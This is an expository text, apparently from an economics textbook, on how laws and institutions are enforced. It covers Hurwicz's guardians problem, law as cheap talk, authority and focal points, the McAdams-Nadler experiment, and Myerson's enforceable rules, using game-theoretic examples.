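In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) denied that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself. Economists sometimes say it does, because no player gains by changing strategy alone, but an equilibrium rules out gains only from strategies that the rules allow. In Maskin's energy example, Alice and Bob choose Top and Left in state 1 and get oil, although Alice would rather have gas. She could bribe the clerk who records the choices, even though the table has no row for that. The claim that an equilibrium enforces itself also assumes that somebody will deliver the oil.

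Hurwicz therefore distinguishes the legal game, which contains only permitted moves, from the true game, which contains every move people can make. Player i's set of legal strategies, Cᵢ, is a subset of Dᵢ, the set of all feasible ones. Enforcement succeeds when people find illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones. The strict version requires each illegal strategy to be worse than some legal one whatever the other players do. Hurwicz thought this requirement was too strong, because a normally law-abiding person may see no advantage in obeying when everyone else breaks the law.

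Enforcement usually needs guardians, such as police officers, and guardians may take bribes. A second set of guardians could watch the first, but they may be corrupt too, and no society has an endless supply of them. The Roman poet Juvenal raised this problem when he asked who will guard the guards.

Hurwicz thought Juvenal was too pessimistic. Some devices need no guardian, such as spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves a car park by the wrong exit. Some people also favour the rules for their own sake and have enough power or respect to restrain corrupt officials below them. Hurwicz calls them "intervenors" and suggests that well-run societies try to pick their judges from among them. Elections can help even where nobody is so principled. If the police are corrupt and their supervisors hold elected office, the voters whom the police guard can throw the supervisors out, so the supervisors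 need no separate guardian above them.

Ambition may also lead officials to enforce the law. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Higher judicial officials, who were not elected, set up a sting and prosecuted the corrupt members. This advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame.

In the simplest closed chain, one guard watches a treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. Hurwicz says this works if being watched keeps people honest. But the three guards could agree to split the treasure and report nothing, so whether they stay honest depends a great deal on what each expects of the other two.

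### A law as cheap talk

In *Laws and Authority*, first drafted in 1998, Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016) imagine a "Game of Life" that includes everybody and every action anyone could take. Passing a law doesn't change what people can do or what physically happens when they do it. If enough strong people try to lock a man up, they will succeed, whether or not the law allows it. If people care only about physical outcomes and the law gives them no new information about the world, the Game of Life has the same equilibria before and after the law passes. A law is therefore cheap talk, and it changes behaviour only by coordinating what people expect of each other.

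The two partners in the prisoner's dilemma can illustrate this. Suppose a legislature sets a fine of 2 for shirking. A lone shirker would then get 6 instead of 8 and two shirkers 4 each instead of 6, so working hard, which pays 7 or 5, would be best whatever the other partner did. But an officer has to issue the fine and a judge has to uphold it. Suppose these are the officer's and the judge's payoffs once somebody has shirked:

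| | Judge: uphold | Judge: dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer: fine** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **Officer: ignore** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The officer wants to issue fines only if the judge upholds them, and the judge wants to be strict only if the officer issues them. The game has two equilibria in which neither official randomises. In one, the officials punish shirking, so the partners work hard. In the other, the officials ignore it, so the partners shirk. The numbers in the table are the same whether or not the legislature has acted, so the two officials could fine shirkers without any law, or even fine people for working hard. The law helps because it leads each official to expect the other to apply it.

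The economist Kaushik Basu independently reached a similar view. In *The republic of beliefs*, Basu (2015) argues that much of the economic analysis of law rests on a flawed method, and that a law's effectiveness is closely tied to people's beliefs. On this view, police officers and judges are players with their own incentives, so an analyst can't assume that they will impose a fine. Basu applies the idea to developing economies, where people often complain that a law looks good on paper but nobody implements it. Kelley (2018), in *Law and society rely upon a 'Republic of Belief'*, reports that Basu's later book also asks why people obey laws at all.

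If laws are cheap talk, people could in principle behave as if a law existed when it does not. Mailath and colleagues imagine a country where everyone pays a tax of 12.27% because the law requires it. If the law disappeared but tax collectors, judges and jailers carried on as before, paying 12.27% would still be everyone's best choice. Legislation still matters, because without an announcement nobody would expect others to settle on such an odd figure.

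They give several real cases in which behaviour and written law came apart:

- During the Second World War, the United States imprisoned native-born Japanese Americans and took their property, despite the constitutional guarantee of due process. The courts, including the Supreme Court, acted as if the law allowed it.
- For much of the twentieth century, in a large part of the United States, a black man who told a white man his opinion risked hanging. The hanging was murder under the written law, but police officers, prosecutors and juries didn't treat it as murder.
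- After the United States took California from Mexico, people there went on applying Mexican law for a long time.
- Merchants in Connecticut openly sold contraceptives for years, although state law prohibited both their sale and their use.

These cases show that a written law is neither necessary nor sufficient for the behaviour it describes. Writing the law down may still affect behaviour in ordinary times, when officials mostly follow it.

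A law may also change what people want. Somebody who would otherwise steal might feel guilty, or fear God's punishment, once stealing is illegal. Mailath and colleagues accept that this is true to some extent, but assume that people care only about physical outcomes. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives a reason for leaving such changes out. If a model lets education change people's tastes, its author can "solve" poverty by teaching the poor to love it. But a model that leaves them out can miss some of the reasons people follow or uphold rules. In Dianat and Freer's auctions, sellers overcharged less when the instructions stated a rule, even though nobody enforced it, and Hurwicz's intervenors uphold rules because they value them.

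### Who has authority

If a legislature's words are cheap talk, so are those of somebody shouting in the street, yet people act on the legislature's. Mailath and colleagues define authority as the ability to influence other people's actions by what one says. Let αᵢ(θᵢ, m) be what person i, of type θᵢ, does after hearing everyone's messages m. Person k has authority over a set A\* of combinations of actions if, for every combination a in A\*, there is a message mₖ\* such that

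αᵢ(θᵢ, (mₖ\*, m₋ₖ)) = aᵢ for every person i, all types θᵢ and all messages m₋ₖ from the others.

This means person k can bring about any combination in the set by naming it. The definition leaves out payoffs, so it describes who has authority but not why others comply.

In their main example, three friends choose between a Bulgarian, a Catalan and a Dutch restaurant. If all three meet at the same restaurant, each friend gets 3 if it is their favourite, 2 if it is their second choice and 1 if it is their last. If they don't all meet, each gets 0. If everyone goes wherever the first friend proposes, the first friend has authority over where they meet. This authority is limited, because the first friend can't send the group to different places. Friends can also divide authority. The first might decide whether they eat downtown, where the Bulgarian and Catalan restaurants are, and let the second,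 who knows the area, pick between those two. Or all three might go wherever a majority wants.

Any of the friends could have this authority, because meeting at any one restaurant is an equilibrium whatever their tastes. If tastes are random, the friend who decides gets 3, while the others expect 2 each. In some situations, though, the payoffs favour giving the authority to a particular person. People have a reason to follow somebody who knows more than they do, and they have little alternative to following someone who refuses to eat anywhere but their own choice.

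Authority of this kind can compel people to do things they hate. A frail Mafia don orders a junior member to kill an informer. The don couldn't hurt him, but the junior member obeys because he expects the others to kill him if he refuses, and each of them has similar reasons to obey.

Mailath and colleagues also sketch how a group might come to follow one person. Three people repeatedly try to choose the better of two actions together, and each has separate information about which is better. They begin by following the majority. If the majority is wrong and one person dissented, they follow the dissenter until that person is wrong and the other two are right, and then return to majority rule. If each person is right 75% of the time, the paper's formula implies that the group follows the majority only half the time, although the majority is right 84% of the time. The other half of the time,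 it follows someone who is no better informed than the others but happened to be right when they were wrong. If one person is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, the group follows the expert 77% of the time.

### A court that protects its authority

A court can lose its authority if it announces rules and people see others ignore them. In another example from Mailath and colleagues, a court decides whether to announce a speed limit. Suppose safer roads give every driver a payoff of 6x, where x is the share of drivers who keep to the limit. Speeding adds 1 − 2x for a prudent driver and 3 − 2x for a reckless one. The term 2x is the expected penalty for speeding, which is higher when few others speed. Reckless drivers therefore always speed, and prudent ones obey only if they expect more than half of drivers to obey.

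Two-thirds of drivers are prudent in one period out of four, and only one-third are in the others. Only the court knows which kind of period it is. All the prudent drivers speed when left to themselves, because each expects at most 47% of drivers to obey.

If the court announces a limit only when two-thirds of drivers are prudent, the prudent drivers believe it, obey and get 4 each. In the other periods everyone speeds and a prudent driver gets 1. The court wants prudent drivers to do well, so it is tempted to announce a limit then too, because they would obey and get 2. But they would then see that most drivers had ignored the court, and in the equilibrium that Mailath and colleagues describe, they would never obey it again.

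A false announcement therefore gives each prudent driver 1 more now but 0.75 less on average in every later period. The court will stay honest if it values a payoff next period at 57% or more of the same payoff now, and two-thirds is enough however much drivers value safety. It is honest because it wants people to believe it later, not because anyone else binds it. Repetition kept Alonso and Matouschek's decision-maker to a rule in much the same way. Mailath and colleagues think the Supreme Court faced a similar choice over the wartime internment. If it had declared the internment unconstitutional, the government might have ignored the ruling, and the Court would then have lost authority.

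### An arbitrator without power

Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, explains property and political leadership in the same way. A taxi passenger gets out, and the $20 she owes falls on the ground between her and the driver. No police officer is near. Each can claim the money or leave it, and a fight costs each of them $1:

| | Passenger: claim | Passenger: leave |
|---|---|---|
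| **Driver: claim** | −1, −1 | 20, 0 |
| **Driver: leave** | 0, 20 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium, the driver claims the money and the passenger doesn't, and in another they do the reverse. In a third, each claims it with probability 20/21 and gains nothing on average, because the expected losses from fighting cancel the expected gains. If the driver had instead met a pedestrian who had just dropped $20, the payoffs would be the same, but both would expect the pedestrian to pick it up. A shared idea of who deserves the money can therefore determine who gets it, even if neither person cares about justice.

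When custom gives no answer, the two can ask a passer-by to arbitrate. The arbitrator can't force anyone to do anything, but if the arbitrator says "the driver should take it", the passenger expects the driver to claim the money, and claiming it too would lower her payoff from 0 to −1. The arbitrator could also toss a coin, which gives each side $10 on average. The loser might then ask for a second toss or a different arbitrator, so the two must agree beforehand on whose decision is final. Myerson suggests that oracles have served this purpose in societies where people believe that nobody may ask a god the same question twice.

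Islanders who face such disputes every day could let one leader decide them all. Myerson notes that they could choose the tallest person or the winner of a chess tournament, as long as everyone expects everyone else to obey. They could also limit a leader's power by ignoring anyone who exceeds it. But an equilibrium can also favour a bully who takes everything while others give way, so the need to coordinate explains why people want some authority but doesn't explain why it would be fair.

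When two rules compete, the more common one has an advantage whatever its merits. In *Focal coordination and language in human evolution*, Myerson considers a population in which two groups use different rules to decide who should claim. Suppose the rules disagree in half of all disputes over $20, and 60% of people follow the first rule. By his formula, followers of the first rule expect $7.90 per dispute and followers of the second expect $6.85, because the latter run into more conflicts. The first rule therefore tends to spread, even if outsiders would consider the second fairer.

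An announcement can only select among equilibria that already exist. For example, several strangers might each write down one name from the group, knowing that if they all write the same name, the person named gets $200 and everyone else gets $100. If somebody puts a crown on one player's head, they may well all write that player's name. If instead each player gets $100 whenever anyone, including that player, writes the player's name, everyone writes their own name and the crown makes no difference. Similarly, an arbitrator who told both the driver and the passenger to leave the money on the ground would fail, because each would want to pick it up if the other obeyed.

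The power to select an equilibrium can also hurt the person who has it. Suppose a craftsman can spend $30 to make a bowl that is worth $50 to a ruler. If everyone expects the ruler to get the bowl only by paying at least $35, the craftsman makes it, and both gain. But if, after the bowl is made, the ruler can decide who owns it, he will award it to himself for nothing. The craftsman foresees this and doesn't make the bowl. Myerson concludes that even an absolute monarch may want limits on his future authority. The ruler has the same problem as Rayco, but he also controls the expectations that would have to hold him to his promise.

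### Advice from a spinner

McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, tested whether words alone can settle a dispute when somebody has to lose. They used the hawk-dove game, another name for the game of chicken. Each player either insists or gives way:

| | Give way | Insist |
|---|---|---|
| **Give way** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Insist** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

The experiment had 103 students. Eight only passed on recommendations, and the other 95 played about nine rounds for $1 a point, never with the same partner twice. In three of the four versions, players saw a recommendation before each round, telling one player to insist and the other to give way. It came from a spinner, a student chosen by lot, or a student who had scored well in a quiz on a recent election. The experimenters secretly gave the student leaders their messages, in the same order as the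 spinner's, and paid them according to how many pairs followed the recommendations. The players were free to ignore them.

| Source of the recommendation | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader chosen by lot | 74% |
| Leader chosen by quiz | 76% |

(The first figure shows how often players happened to choose what the others' recommendation would have been.)

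Each kind of recommendation raised compliance by a statistically significant amount. The quiz-winning leader raised it significantly more than the spinner did, but the leader chosen by lot did not, although the two kinds of leader had about the same effect. Students were more willing to give way than to insist, but a recommendation raised compliance about equally in both cases.

Afterwards, the students rated choices that followed the recommendation as fairer than those that did not, at 5.3 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale. They considered it especially unfair to insist after being told to give way, even though the recommendation might have come from a spinner. McAdams and Nadler suggest that people may come to think that whatever coordinates them is fair.

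The effect is real but much weaker than that of a binding rule. A selfish player who expects a partner to comply more than half the time should always comply, yet even with the quiz-winning leader, players went against the advice in about a quarter of their choices. If partners' choices were independent, both followed the recommendation in at most 58% of pairings.

The experiment tests only one part of the theory. It applies to disputes in which both sides consider a fight the worst outcome, as two neighbours might over a boundary. If one neighbour would rather fight than lose the land, there is no equilibrium in which that neighbour gives way, so an instruction to do so cannot work as a focal point. McAdams and Nadler also deliberately left out sanctions, but do not deny that they matter. Rasmusen, in a review of two books on the subject, thinks coercion dominates law, either directly or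 by supporting norms that people have internalised, although a considerable part of law serves other purposes such as coordination. Bednar (2005) shows that a model of law as sanctions is consistent with one of law as a focal point. In the example of the officer and the judge, the fine deters the partners, and expectations lead the officials to impose it.

### Rules as part of a larger game

It is tempting to say that an institution is an equilibrium of a larger game, but this isn't quite right. Two chess players follow the rules although either could grab the other's king, perhaps because cheating would damage their reputation. An equilibrium would specify every move they make, whereas the rules of chess leave them free to play well or badly. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, therefore describes an institution as a set of legal strategies for each player. Its rules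 are enforceable if, for every player i, all legal strategies c₋ᵢ of the others and every illegal strategy dᵢ, there is a legal strategy cᵢ such that

Uᵢ(cᵢ, c₋ᵢ) > Uᵢ(dᵢ, c₋ᵢ),

where Uᵢ is the player's payoff. Each player then wants to stay within the rules if the others do. A set of strategies with this property is called a curb set, short for "closed under rational behaviour".

Myerson's condition is weaker than Hurwicz's strict condition. The officer who is supposed to fine shirkers would rather ignore them if the judge dismissed the fines, so the strict condition fails. Myerson's condition holds because it assumes the judge obeys the rules too. It also holds for the opposite custom, in which officers ignore shirking and judges dismiss any fine. Many sets of rules can therefore be enforceable in the same society, and its history and culture help determine which one it has. Anyone could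 write a rival constitution on a bigger piece of parchment, as Myerson says, but people who accept the existing one would punish them for treason.

The officials who punish others need a reason to do their job. Myerson draws on a 1974 theory by Gary Becker and George Stigler, in which officials behave because they have something to lose. If an official could gain $10,000 from a corrupt act and has a one in ten chance of being caught, the rewards the official would forfeit must be worth at least $100,000. The government could recover the cost by charging people for the office. But the leader would then be tempted to convict honest officials and sell their posts again.

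In Myerson's model, a leader owes a governor future rewards, which Myerson calls the governor's credit. Suppose her credit is now 13, and she will rebel if it falls below 10. Any crisis in her province must reduce her expected credit by 2, so that she has a reason to prevent crises. If a crisis simply reduced her credit to 11, the next would reduce it to 9 and she would rebel. The leader should instead call her to court and hold a lottery. With probability 11/12 she keeps her post with a credit of 12, and otherwise she loses everything, so her expected credit is 11.

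The leader has to run this lottery honestly, but he would always rather dismiss the governor, because he could then sell the post to somebody else. Myerson argues that other high officials must therefore watch him. If they see him cheat a governor, they will stop trusting his promises to them, and they may become corrupt or rebel. This closes Hurwicz's circle without assuming that anyone is honest by nature. It also makes a constitution depend on particular people. In Myerson's view, the first American officeholders, who expected to enjoy the privileges of office, were as essential to the constitution as its text.

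### When to treat a rule as fixed

A binding mechanism is thus part of an equilibrium in a larger game. The clinic planner would keep to her rule if the penalty for breaking it were greater than 4. Voters or colleagues could impose that penalty by removing her from office, but each would have to expect enough of the others to join in.

It is still valid to analyse a mechanism as if its rules were fixed. Suppose the rules are enforceable in Myerson's sense, and take any equilibrium of the legal game in which nobody randomises. No player gains by switching to another legal strategy, or to an illegal one, since any illegal strategy is worse than some legal one. The equilibrium is therefore also an equilibrium of the true game. If a payment of 1.1 makes Sally honest when a court is sure to enforce it, she can also be honest in the larger game, where the judge and the bailiff choose too.

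Full implementation does not carry over to the true game in the same way. With a payment of 1.1, honesty was the only equilibrium as long as Rayco had to pay. But the true game may also have an equilibrium in which judges don't enforce such contracts, Rayco doesn't pay and Sally's words carry no information. A designer can write rules that eliminate bad equilibria among the people who follow them, but whether the rules are followed still depends on which equilibrium is played in the true game.

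Treating a rule as fixed is safest when nothing that happens under it could change whether people enforce it. One payment to Sally will hardly alter what judges expect of each other. A speed limit that most drivers visibly ignore can weaken the next one, so the court has to consider its own authority when deciding what to announce. Elections are harder still because the winner may take command of the police and appoint the judges. An incumbent who loses but expects those officials to stay loyal can ask them to ignore the count.
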